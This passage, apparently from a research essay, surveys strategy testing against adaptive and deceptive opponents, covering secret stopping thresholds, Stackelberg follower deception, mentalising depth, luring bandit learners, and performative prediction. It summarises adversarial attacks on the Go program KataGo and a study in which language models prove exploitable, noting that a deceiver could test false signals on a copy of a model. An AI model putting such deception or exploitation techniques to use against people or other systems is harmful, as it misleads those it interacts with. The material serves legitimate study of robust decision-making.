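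- Take two stones, leaving four. The opponent should take one and errs by taking two.
- Take one stone, leaving five. The opponent should take two and errs by taking one.

Each game starts with the same stones, but the opponent remembers earlier games. Lyu and Xu suppose that the opponent's chance of making an error shrinks by a constant factor each time it reaches the same position. If that chance starts at 80 percent and the factor is 0.99, a player who keeps using one strategy wins about 20 of the first 29 games, or 70 percent. By then, the player's chance of winning the next game has fallen to just under 60 percent.

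Lyu and Xu define a strategy's value as its probability of winning the next game, given everything that has happened so far. An adaptive opponent can change this value after the last practice game, so the player has to estimate it without any results that reflect the change. Against a fixed opponent, the value is the same before every game, so the past win rate is a fair estimate of it.

### Validity and success

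The player wants a strategy whose value is at least some target q, and accepts an error probability of ε. Lyu and Xu set two requirements:

- Validity: the probability of selecting a strategy whose value has already fallen below q is at most ε.
- Success: the player selects a strategy that meets the target within N practice games, with probability at least 1 − ε.

A player who always abstains satisfies validity but never succeeds. Validity must hold however quickly the opponent adapts, as long as its repairs last, meaning that once a strategy's value drops below q, it stays at or below q while the player keeps using that strategy. Success is only possible against slower opponents. It is required whenever some strategy's value starts at least Δ above the target and no value falls by more than λ per game.

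### Why the shared history is not enough

Suppose the player has one strategy, sees only wins and losses, and uses them to decide when to stop. The opponent sees the same results, so an opponent who knows the player's stopping rule also knows when the player will stop. Suppose also that the target is 0.6, the error tolerance is 0.05, and there are two possible opponents. The first always leaves the player an 80 percent chance of winning. The second does the same until the player stops, then fixes its weakness before the next game, reducing the player's chance to zero.

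Until the player stops, both opponents produce any sequence of wins and losses with the same probability, so the player selects the strategy equally often against both. Every selection against the second opponent is wrong, so a valid rule can select the strategy at most 5 percent of the time. But a successful rule must select it at least 95 percent of the time against the first opponent, so no such rule can meet both requirements. Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to select doesn't help, because the opponent makes its repair either way.

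The player therefore has to keep the stopping time secret. Even then, an opponent could decide in advance to fix its weakness right after, for example, game 50, and the first 50 results wouldn't reveal this. So the player can select right after any particular game with probability at most ε. If ε is 5 percent, the player needs at least 19 possible stopping points to bring the total probability of selecting to 95 percent.

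This is a worst-case argument, and few real opponents know exactly how the modeler decides when to stop. But a modeler who wants a guarantee without knowing how the opponent learns has to allow for an opponent who knows the exact stopping rule.

### A private threshold

Lyu and Xu's solution is the Sequential Private Accumulated-excess Rule (SPAR). It works as follows for a single strategy:

1. Draw a secret threshold U at random between 0 and 1. Set a running measure of evidence, K, to a small cap κ, and set a total, S, to zero.
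2. After a win, multiply K by 1 + δ/q. After a loss, multiply it by 1 − δ/(1 − q). Here δ is a small margin above the target, and K grows on average if the strategy wins often enough.
3. If K is now above κ, add the excess to S and return K to κ.
4. Select the strategy as soon as S reaches U. Abstain if the practice games run out first.

The opponent can calculate S from the results but does not know U, so it cannot tell when the player will stop. The chance that the player selects after any one game is at most the increase in S from that game. Once the value falls below the target, K + S no longer rises on average, so S is expected to grow by only about κ more. Lyu and Xu choose κ so that the total chance of a wrong selection is at most ε.

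With a target of 0.6 and a δ of 0.05, a win multiplies K by 1.083 and a loss multiplies it by 0.875. For an error tolerance of 0.05 and a long series of games, κ is about 0.046. If the strategy keeps winning 80 percent of its games, S rises by about 0.0018 per game, and the player selects the strategy after about 280 games on average.

### How many games it takes

Up to constant factors, a player can meet both requirements with a single strategy when

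N ≥ q(1 − q)/(εΔ²) and Δ/λ ≥ q(1 − q)/(εΔ²).

The first condition requires the player to have enough practice games, and the second requires the advantage to last long enough to use them. Lyu and Xu prove that both are necessary when the margin Δ is small. If validity only had to cover opponents that never change, log(1/ε) would replace 1/ε in the first condition.

For a target q of 0.6, an initial margin Δ of 0.2 and an error tolerance of 0.05, q(1 − q)/Δ² is 0.24/0.04 = 6. The player needs about 6/0.05 = 120 games, compared with 6 × log 20, or about 18, against opponents that never change. The margin must last all 120 games, so it can shrink by at most 0.2/120, or about 0.0017, per game. The following table ignores constant factors.

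| Initial margin | Error tolerance | Games needed | Games needed for unchanging opponents only | Largest loss of margin per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 120 | 18 | 0.0017 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 600 | 28 | 0.00033 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 480 | 72 | 0.00021 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of games needed and cuts the tolerable rate of loss to an eighth. The stone-game opponent learns too fast even for the first row, since its error rate falls by 0.008 in the first game.

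A player can use these figures to see how the requirements scale, but not to decide how many games to plan. With the constants Lyu and Xu prove sufficient, the first row becomes 6,400 games and a loss of about 0.000013 per game. Their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 1,000, and the true requirement could be anywhere between them.

The player faces this penalty even if the opponent never adapts, because the results alone can't rule out that it will. The bounds also apply to games with graded scores between 0 and 1, so they cover average payoffs as well as win rates.

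When the player has several strategies, it runs short trials of each, then applies SPAR to the first that looks good enough. If the strategies exploit the same weakness, testing one reduces the value of the others, and the advantage has to last through all the trials. Policies optimized to different degrees against one opponent model probably have this problem, because they exploit the same predicted mistakes.

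### Simulations

Lyu and Xu compared SPAR with three other methods in 20,000 simulated runs of each of three settings. In the first setting, the target was 0.6 and the player had four strategies and 96,000 games. Three strategies had a constant win rate of 55 percent. The fourth strategy's win rate started at 80 percent, fell to 62 percent between its 400th and 600th uses, and fell again to 59 percent between its 55,000th and 65,000th. All methods used the same short trials to choose a candidate.

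| Method | Correct selection | Wrong selection | Abstained | Average games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 94.5% | 0% | 5.5% | 15,041 |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 79.6% | 0% | 20.4% | 20,522 |
| Test on one randomly chosen block of games | 29.1% | 0.1% | 70.8% | 51,692 |
| Binomial test on all remaining games | 0.2% | 94.6% | 5.2% | 95,258 |

The binomial test, the usual way to check whether a win rate exceeds a target, used the most data. It almost always selected a strategy whose win rate had already fallen below the target, because tens of thousands of earlier wins outweighed the recent decline. The results were similar when the first decline took 100 uses instead of 200. In the third setting, the candidate's win rate dropped after its 100th and 100,000th wins. SPAR selected correctly in 97.1 percent of runs and the likelihood-ratio test in 53.3 percent, while the binomial test always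 abstained.

The likelihood-ratio test never made a wrong selection in these simulations, although it uses only the results to decide when to stop. The simulated opponents changed after a fixed number of uses or wins, and none tried to anticipate when the player would stop. The simulations show that SPAR can be efficient, but they don't test it against the kind of opponent that makes a secret threshold necessary.

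### Rock-paper-scissors against an adaptive bot

Lyu and Xu also used data from *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), in which people played 300 rounds against bots that exploited patterns in their moves. The bot they chose counts how often the player repeats their previous move, switches to the move that beats it (paper after rock, for example) or switches to the move that loses to it (scissors after rock). It predicts that the player will do whichever of these they have done most often, and plays the move that beats the predicted one.

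Suppose the counts are 39 repeats, 32 switches to the winning move and 28 switches to the losing move. The bot predicts a repeat, so a player who has just played rock can expect paper and win with scissors, the move that loses to rock. If the player keeps switching to the losing move, they win 11 rounds in a row. The two leading counts are then tied at 39, and the chance of winning the next round is 50 percent. After that round, the bot predicts the switch and the chance is zero. This drop can't be predicted from the 11 wins alone, but it is easy to predict for anyone who knows the bot's learning rule.

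For each of 21 participants, Lyu and Xu took the bot's counts after round 100 and let their procedure choose the moves from then on, so the human data only set the starting point. The candidates were the three kinds of move, and a draw counted as a loss. With a target of 0.55 and 80 more rounds, the procedure selected a strategy that still met the target in 8.81 percent of replays, and the likelihood-ratio test did so in 4.76 percent. With 200 more rounds, the procedure's rate fell to 1.55 percent and the other methods always abstained.

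More testing gave worse results because the larger budget lengthened the first trial from 2 rounds to 32. By the time that trial ended, the bot had often learned the strategy.

The participants themselves did much better. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, report that 17 of 21 people won more rounds than they lost against what appears to be the same bot. People could change their approach whenever it stopped working, while Lyu and Xu's procedure had to find one strategy that would still work after the test. A player can therefore do well over a whole match without being able to predict how well a particular strategy will do next. People did worse against bots that tracked more complex patterns, and only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 at least broke even against the two hardest.

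### Fitting a curve to a moving opponent

To plot an overoptimization curve, the modeler must measure the payoff at several levels of optimization against the same opponent. If the modeler tests the levels one after another, each measurement after the first is made against an opponent that has learned from the earlier tests.

The resulting curve can look regular and still be wrong. Suppose the true payoff against the original opponent is d − 0.25d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence, as in the best-of-n formula. The modeler tests seven levels from d = 0 to d = 3 in steps of 0.5, and each test lowers the payoff in all later tests by 0.15.

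| d | Original opponent | Tested from low to high | Tested from high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Fitted peak | d = 2.0 | d = 1.4 | d = 2.6 |

The estimated KL divergence at the peak is 2.0 nats in one order and 6.8 in the other, but the correct value is 4.0. All three columns lie exactly on parabolas, so these errors can't be detected from the quality of the fit.

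Testing the levels in random order would remove this bias on average if every test taught the opponent the same amount, but the opponent may learn more from the more exploitative policies. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive change, which would happen anyway, from active change, which the agent's own actions cause. In its example, a robot earns 10 points a day by running and 8 by walking, but running wears out its motors and lowers future rewards for both. If the robot mostly runs while collecting data, the rewards for walking also decline, and someone using a simple forecast would wrongly attribute that decline to walking. In the same way, a cautious policy may look worse than it is if the modeler tests it between aggressive ones.

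Chandak and colleagues can correct for this if performance changes by a fixed rule, so that the same policy always has the same effect on later performance. If changes are arbitrary, useful forecasts may be impossible. Relying on recent data helps only for a while, since *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) reports that sliding-window estimates are significantly biased for the distant future.

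### Resetting the opponent

If the opponent is a program, the modeler may be able to restore a saved copy after every game. Each test then measures the same value, and the modeler can run any number of tests. In the earlier example, the number of games needed falls from about 120 to about 18.

In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reconstruct 75 game-playing programs from their behavior. The models could watch each program play and write opponents to probe it. The best model closed 72 percent of the initial gap between its reconstruction's actions and the target's, and the weakest closed 34 percent. In about 81,000 further simulated games, models won more often when they could use a reconstruction to plan against the target. Rahmani and colleagues point out that their targets don't adapt, hide their strategies or react to probing, and that real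 agents may be much harder to reconstruct.

Testing against a saved copy of the opponent gives only the frozen curve, one of the three possible payoff curves. That curve correctly predicts the first game against the real opponent, which has not seen the tests, but it becomes less reliable as the match goes on.

Attacks on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, show that an accurate result against one version can be a poor guide to the next. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained attackers against saved versions of KataGo and found that different versions had different weaknesses. KataGo's developers then added positions from the main attack to its training, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that, after retraining, that attacker won 47 percent of its games against a version from May 2023. A new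 attacker, which used a different weakness, won 91 percent against the strongest version from the end of 2023, though KataGo searched fewer positions per move in that test.

A modeler can measure payoff against an opponent that keeps learning by resetting the opponent before each trial. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), each training trial starts with a fresh co-player, which then updates its policy after every episode. A modeler could run one trial like this at each level of optimization and plot the accumulated payoff, or the payoff after it settles if the trials are long enough. This requires copying the opponent's learning rule and memory as well as its current policy, and running the tests in private. A modeler can't meet either condition when testing against a rival's program on a public website, because the owner can record the games and update the program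 at any time.

### Opponents that cannot be reset

People remember earlier games, so a modeler cannot test the same person twice under the same conditions. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* when they tested Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, against the champion Pim Niemeijer. They spread 20 games over three weeks, which gave him time to look for weaknesses, and told him that the program would not adapt. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

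A standard test gives a probability below 0.00026 for a result this good if the program were no more likely to win than lose, but Sokota and colleagues note that the test assumes independent games with constant odds, and that the actual games were far from that. The match is still strong evidence that Ataraxos was better, because it won so clearly even though only Niemeijer could adapt. Finding the peak of a curve would require measuring much smaller differences between several versions of the program, and Niemeijer would have used what they learned from one version against the next.

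Researchers can instead recruit new people for each level of optimization. The resulting curve is a population average that may not fit any one person, and it describes how people play against someone new. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites evidence that players stay closer to equilibrium when they first meet an opponent, and later use what they have learned to exploit that opponent.

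Markets and rival firms offer even fewer opportunities for repeated tests. Chandak and colleagues make this point about public health, which has a single long history that nobody can rewind. A trader can test a strategy repeatedly on recorded prices, but those prices don't react to the trades, so the record works like a saved copy of the market. A firm that cuts its prices to see how its main competitor responds can't make the competitor forget the cut before testing a larger one. It could simulate the competitor instead, but the results would depend on the same kind of opponent model whose errors the test was meant to reveal.

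## Opponents that deceive the modeler

An opponent that merely adapts tries to earn as much as it can from the modeler's current policy. A deceiver accepts a lower payoff for a while to teach the modeler something false, and expects to gain back more than it gave up. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the example of a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. This deception works on anyone who predicts future play from past play, as nearly every opponent model does. Li and Huang's second adaptive opponent was a simple deceiver that displayed a weakness and then punished the agent for exploiting it.

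The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes deception as the mirror image of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers an agent's goals from its behavior. A deceptive agent chooses its behavior so that the observer infers the wrong goals.

A player can sometimes deceive an opponent without sacrificing any payoff. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) considers a player who knows what the other player has observed and that the other expects equilibrium play. This player can depart from the equilibrium without its expected payoff falling below what the equilibrium guarantees. In the cases below, the deceiver usually has to accept a loss first.

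### A poacher who imitates another

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, work out how a follower can deceive a leader who is still learning about it:

1. The leader knows which sets of payoffs, or "types," the follower might have, but not which one is real.
2. The leader tries out strategies and infers the type from the follower's responses.
3. The follower consistently responds as a different type would.
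4. The leader commits to the best strategy against the type it has inferred, and the follower stays in character.

In the main example, a defender can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. The value of a successful attack depends on black-market prices, so the poacher can be one of two types, A or B, which the defender considers equally likely.

| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Defender | Poacher, type A | Poacher, type B |
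|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the defender should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 from either area, and if the poacher breaks ties in the defender's favor, it attacks area 1 and the defender earns 0.5. Against type B, the defender should split patrols evenly between the two areas, which earns the defender 0.

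Suppose the defender tests the poacher by spending 60 percent of the time patrolling area 1. An honest type A attacks area 1 and earns 0.6 on average, while an honest type B attacks area 2. A type A poacher who poses as type B must attack area 2 and lose 0.2. The defender then commits to an even split, and the poacher can attack area 1 for an average of 1 point instead of 0. The poacher gives up 0.8 points in each test and gains 1 in each later round. The defender earns 0 instead of 0.5.

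The defender can remove this incentive by patrolling area 1 just over half the time against anyone who looks like type B. A real type B then attacks area 2, and an impostor has to do the same and loses a third of a point on average. The defender gives up only 0.005 points against type B and again earns 0.5 against type A. This assumes the impostor keeps imitating type B after the defender commits. An impostor who attacked area 1 anyway would earn about 1 point per round until the defender noticed.

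Such remedies are hard to find in general. Gan and colleagues prove that with N types, no efficient algorithm can guarantee the leader much more than 1/N of the best achievable payoff unless P = NP. A simple algorithm guarantees 1/N, and the problem is tractable when the number of types is small and fixed.

### Choosing the best lie

The poacher could imitate only one other type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower pretend to have any payoffs. In the paper's example, each player has two options. The leader earns 1 point if both players choose their first option, and otherwise nothing. If the follower chooses its first option, it earns 1 point when the leader chooses the leader's second option, and otherwise nothing. If the follower chooses its second option, it always earns α.

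If the leader chooses its first option with probability x, the follower earns 1 − x from its first option and α from its second, so the follower switches to its second once x exceeds 1 − α. The leader's best commitment is x = 1 − α, which earns the leader 1 − α and the follower α.

Suppose α is really 0.2, but the follower always acts as if it were 0.9. The leader then commits to x = 0.1 instead of 0.8, so its payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and the follower's rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The follower gives up some payoff to keep up the lie while the leader is learning. If the leader tries x = 0.5, for example, the follower has to choose its second option and earn 0.2 instead of 0.5.

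Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, and no other outcome. The maximin payoff is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower does this by threatening to answer every other commitment in a way that hurts the leader. The proof shows that the follower can always find false payoffs that fit these responses and produce the outcome, so the leader won't become suspicious because the responses fit no possible payoffs. The follower can also compute the best false payoffs efficiently. Unless the leader's own payoffs contain certain ties, the follower can make its preferred outcome the leader's only optimal choice by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff. In the example, the leader's maximin payoff is 0, so the follower can take nearly everything.

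In a zero-sum game, the follower gains nothing from this kind of lie, because an honest best responder would also hold the leader to its maximin payoff. The follower profits only in games where the leader could earn more than that against an honest follower. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the best lie in many security games is to pretend that the game is zero-sum, which leaves the leader with its maximin payoff. The paper also considers a follower who doesn't initially know the leader's payoffs and explores them until it learns the best manipulation.

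A no-regret algorithm does not protect the leader either. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) points out that if the follower sticks to a false response rule, the leader learns the best action against that rule, which is the action the follower wanted it to take.

### A regular curve with the wrong peak

We can calculate the effect on an overoptimization curve in the example with α. Suppose the leader starts by choosing its first option 5 percent of the time, then increases x in steps and records its payoff at each step.

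| x | KL (nats) | Leader's payoff, honest follower | Leader's payoff, deceptive follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.38 | 0 | 0 |

The deceptive follower moves the peak to a KL divergence about 90 times smaller. The leader could not detect this from its data, because the false model predicts every response correctly, including those not used to build it, and repeating the measurements gives the same results. Restoring a saved copy of the follower before each test would not help, because the copy would follow the same false rule. A consistent deceiver can therefore choose where the curve peaks while keeping the curve perfectly predictable.

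### When more data makes things worse

Aouad and colleagues showed that, with a fixed reward model, additional honest comparisons raise the achievable gold score, though slowly. Data from a deceiver can lower the modeler's payoff. Gan and colleagues give a game in which this loss is extreme. Its payoffs follow, with the smallest set to 0.01.

| Leader's option | Follower's option | Leader | Follower, type A | Follower, type B |
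|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| First | Second | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second | First | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Second | Second | 0.01 | 1 | 0.8 |

An honest type A always chooses its second option, and an honest type B always chooses its first. If both types are equally likely, a leader who ignores all data and always plays its first option earns 0.5 on average, while a leader who learns the type from honest responses earns 0.505. But type B earns only 0.2 when the leader recognizes it and 0.8 when the leader mistakes it for type A, so it poses as type A. The leader who trusts the data then earns 0.01 against either type.

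A few responses are enough to deceive the leader. Suppose the leader starts with its first option and treats each response as 90 percent reliable evidence of the follower's type. After two responses typical of type A, the odds are 81 to 1 in favor of A, but the first option still has the higher expected payoff because the leader's choice affects its payoff much more against type B. After a third, the odds are 729 to 1 and the leader switches. Type B loses 0.2 points in each of those three rounds by posing as type A, and recovers all 0.6 in the first round after the switch. After ten such responses, the leader would put the odds at about 3.5 billion to 1 in favor of the wrong type.

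This argument assumes a patient opponent. Suppose the poacher values each round at a fraction γ of the round before, and the defender runs n tests before committing for good. The poacher gains from posing as type B only if γⁿ is greater than 4/9. This means γ has to exceed 0.44 with one test, 0.92 with 10 tests, and 0.992 with 100. A defender who can wait long enough can therefore make lying unprofitable for a short-sighted poacher. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes earlier research that turned this idea into learning algorithms for a patient leader facing a follower who discounts the future.

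A false model can even help the modeler. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Gan and colleagues describe, an honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too and both lose 2 points. If the follower pretends to value mutual cooperation, the leader is wrong about the follower's payoffs but can safely cooperate, and both lose only 1.

### Depth of mentalising

A leader who suspects a lie can include deceivers among its hypotheses, but some modelers cannot. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains why in terms of depth of mentalising, the number of layers of "she thinks that he thinks" an agent can represent. An agent at level −1 does not model others. A level 0 agent models others as level −1, a level 1 agent models others as level 0, and so on.

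A level 0 agent cannot represent a level 1 opponent, because that opponent includes a model of the level 0 agent. The agent would need to model its own reasoning, including its current reasoning, and the hierarchy rules out such self-reference. Bayesian learning only moves probability among hypotheses the agent already has, so with more data the agent becomes more confident in whichever wrong hypothesis fits best.

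Alon and colleagues showed this in simulations of a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The level-0 receiver considers three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as they can, and differ in the minimum share they insist on. The receiver rejects low offers from these two, which makes them offer more, but it accepts anything from a random sender because rejecting an offer wouldn't affect the next one.

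A level 1 sender takes advantage of this by posing as a random one. It opens with a generous offer that a self-interested sender would almost never make, then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so a long run of low ones gives the receiver no evidence that the sender isn't random. The sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the share it insisted on.

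### Noticing deception without understanding it

The receiver can still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave it two checks, which it applies to every kind of sender it can model. The first compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, the file-compression program, and compares the result with simulated sequences. A run of nearly identical offers compresses much better than a random sequence. The second compares the receiver's total reward with simulated totals. If no kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver stops relying on its model and rejects all further offers. This hurts both players, but a sender that reasons deeply enough to deceive the receiver can also foresee the punishment and has a reason to avoid it.

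At one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. The sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total within a plausible range.

The receiver did not always earn more when the ratio was lower. Some settings cut its reward against one of the deceptive senders by more than half. Strict settings also made it reject senders whose offers really were random, and no setting was best against every sender. The researchers assume that the deceptive sender knows exactly how the checks work. They compare the result to Goodhart's law because the sender optimizes its offers to stay just inside the limits.

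They also tested the method in a zero-sum game. A coin toss selects one of two payoff tables, which list what the row player wins from the column player. Only the row player knows which table was selected. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player has to guess the table from the row player's moves.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
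| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player who doesn't model others chooses the row with the higher average payoff, which is the top row in table 1 and the bottom row in table 2. A level 0 column player can infer the table from this choice and pick the column where it loses nothing. A level 1 row player bluffs by playing the bottom row in table 1. The level 0 column player concludes that the table is 2, picks left and loses 4 points. A level 2 column player recognizes the bluff and picks right, so the row player loses 2 points. The level 1 row player cannot represent such an opponent, so it attributes the surprising choice to chance and keeps bluffing.

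The same bluff earns 4 points per round against the opponent it was designed for and −2 against an opponent that reasons one step deeper. When the researchers gave the row player a similar check on its opponent's moves, the check detected that the column player was not behaving like a level 0 opponent. The row player then switched to the top row, which has the better worst case, and both players earned 0 from then on. In a zero-sum game, this defensive play guarantees a minimum payoff. In the ultimatum game, the defense works only if the sender takes the threat into account.

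### Overestimating the opponent

Overestimating how deeply the opponent reasons can also lower the modeler's payoff. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) uses a game in which a player repeatedly picks one of two boxes. The player gains 50 points from one box and loses 50 from the other, and an opponent decides which is which. Levels of reasoning start at 0, for an agent that ignores the other player. A level 3 player exploited a level 2 opponent but failed to exploit a level 1 opponent, because it expected deeper reasoning than the opponent used.

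The researchers then had the player count how often each of the two possibilities correctly predicted the opponent's move. The player soon assigned most of the probability to the correct level. This works only if the true level is among those the player considers, so it can't protect against an opponent that is deeper than all of them.

Overoptimization weakened smoothly as Gao and colleagues' reward models got larger. An extra level of reasoning, by contrast, can raise the payoff against one opponent and lower it against another. But a player can still do well with an inexact model of its opponent. In the same box game, a level 2 player that modeled its opponent as a level 1 learner earned around 40 of a possible 50 points, even though the opponent only tracked the player's recent choices.

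### Luring a bandit learner

A leader can also deceive a follower who is learning. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study followers that use an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, a standard way to choose among actions with unknown rewards. In round t, the follower gives each action a score of

average reward so far + c√(log t / N),

where N is the number of times it has tried the action and c sets how much it explores. It then picks the action with the highest score. The rule works well when each action's rewards come from a source that doesn't change. Here the rewards depend on what the leader does.

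The leader first makes one target action highly rewarding for the follower, which gives that action a high average reward. The leader then switches to a strategy that serves its own interests. The target action is no longer the follower's best choice, but the follower keeps choosing it for a while because the earlier rewards keep its average high.

The result covers games in which the leader has one strategy that makes the target the follower's best action, and another that makes it a worse choice for the follower but pays the leader more than the Stackelberg value. The leader has to know both players' payoffs and the follower's running averages. If it returns to the Stackelberg strategy once the follower escapes, deception is sure to beat the Stackelberg value when

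locked-in rounds × gain per round > set-up rounds × loss per round.

Kocabay and colleagues tested the method in a game where the leader's set-up strategy gives the follower 1 point for the target action and the leader nothing. The leader then switches to a strategy that earns it 1 point whenever the follower chooses the target action, which now gives the follower 0.45, while its other action gives 0.55. The follower's rewards during set-up did not indicate that this drop was coming. After about 1,000 set-up rounds, it kept choosing the target action for another 3,500.

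Over 200,000 rounds, the deceptive leader collected 150,188 points, compared with 95,009 for a leader that used the Stackelberg strategy throughout. It still fell short of the game's Stackelberg value, which is 10/11 of a point per round, or about 181,800 points in total. Relative to that value, the leader gained about 320 points in the 3,500 locked-in rounds and lost about 910 during the set-up.

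The comparison leader did so badly because its strategy left the follower indifferent between the two actions, and nothing in UCB makes the follower break the tie in the leader's favor. A leader that made the target slightly better for the follower, as Deng and colleagues recommend, would come much closer to 181,800. Most of the deceptive leader's advantage came after the follower had escaped. That leader then returned to the Stackelberg strategy, and the follower chose the target most of the time because its history with the target was favorable.

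The method failed in randomly generated games with ten actions per player. The follower escaped after 2 rounds, and the deceptive leader averaged 2,107 points, compared with 9,897 for the Stackelberg strategy. In the original test game, a follower that reset its averages after a sudden drop in rewards escaped after 3 rounds, and deception then earned slightly less than the Stackelberg strategy. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) describes a related weakness in learners that test random changes to their play. An opponent who discovers those changes can distort the learner's estimate of which direction to move in.

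An opponent that wants to deceive a learner has to predict how the learner will react to false evidence, which is easier when many people use the same program. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that in a version of matching pennies, most language models remain exploitable by an opportunistic opponent, even when an external randomizer carries out their chosen mixture. Several of them adjust their mixture to their own payoffs, although in equilibrium it should depend on the opponent's. The paper warns that people who delegate decisions to the same model may share its biases, and that opponents could learn them. The opponent in that experiment exploits habits the model already has, but a deceiver could also test false signals on a copy of the model before the game begins.

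## Conditions under which regular curves survive

Most of the adaptive opponents discussed so far have made the modeler's forecasts inaccurate. But many real opponents respond only slightly, slowly or inconsistently, and a fitted curve may still be useful against them. The best mathematical support for this comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine learning about models whose use changes the data they predict.

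### Predictions that change their target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether loan applicants will default. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model retrained on recent loans therefore learns from outcomes that the previous model helped to cause. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model.

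An opponent model has the same feedback. The modeler plays according to the model, the opponent reacts to that play, and the modeler refits the model to the new behavior. Some cases of this feedback are also examples of Goodhart's law. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a family that buys books because a model of school success counts the books in a home. But it notes that the target can also move without manipulation, as when drivers follow a traffic forecast onto a quiet road and fill it.

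Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the model's parameters move by a distance x, the distribution of the data moves by at most εx. The distance between distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counted as probability times the distance it has to travel.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. The loss is the model's measure of its own error.
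- The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum. With a large γ, a small change in the data barely moves the best model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also titled *Performative Prediction*, gives a short proof that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the model changes by x, the data shift by at most εx. The slope of the loss then changes by at most εβx, so its minimum moves by at most εβx/γ. When the ratio is below 1, each retraining therefore moves the model less than the one before.

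The theorem assumes that the modeler sees the full distribution of responses to each model. With finite samples, the guarantee in the 2021 paper allows ε to be only half as large, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features in the data. The theory also assumes that responses depend only on the current model, so it does not cover an opponent who remembers earlier models and retaliates for them.

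### An opponent that overcorrects

Suppose a poker player predicts how often an opponent bluffs. A higher prediction leads the player to call more, so the opponent bluffs less. If the prediction is 30 percent, the opponent bluffs 30 percent of the time, so this prediction is stable. Each one-point increase in the prediction lowers the bluffing frequency by s points. After each session, the player replaces the prediction with the frequency just observed, which minimizes the squared error. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio εβ/γ is s.

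The table shows how often the opponent bluffs if the first prediction is 34 percent.

| Session | s = 0.5 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 31.0% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 29.9% | 0% |
| 6 | 30.1% | 75.0% |
| 7 | 30.0% | 0% |

The error halves each session below the threshold, but above it the error grows by half each session until the opponent alternates between never bluffing and bluffing 75 percent of the time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for any β and γ, retraining can fail to converge once the sensitivity ε reaches γ/β. If the loss has no minimum curvature or is not smooth, retraining can fail to converge at any positive ε.

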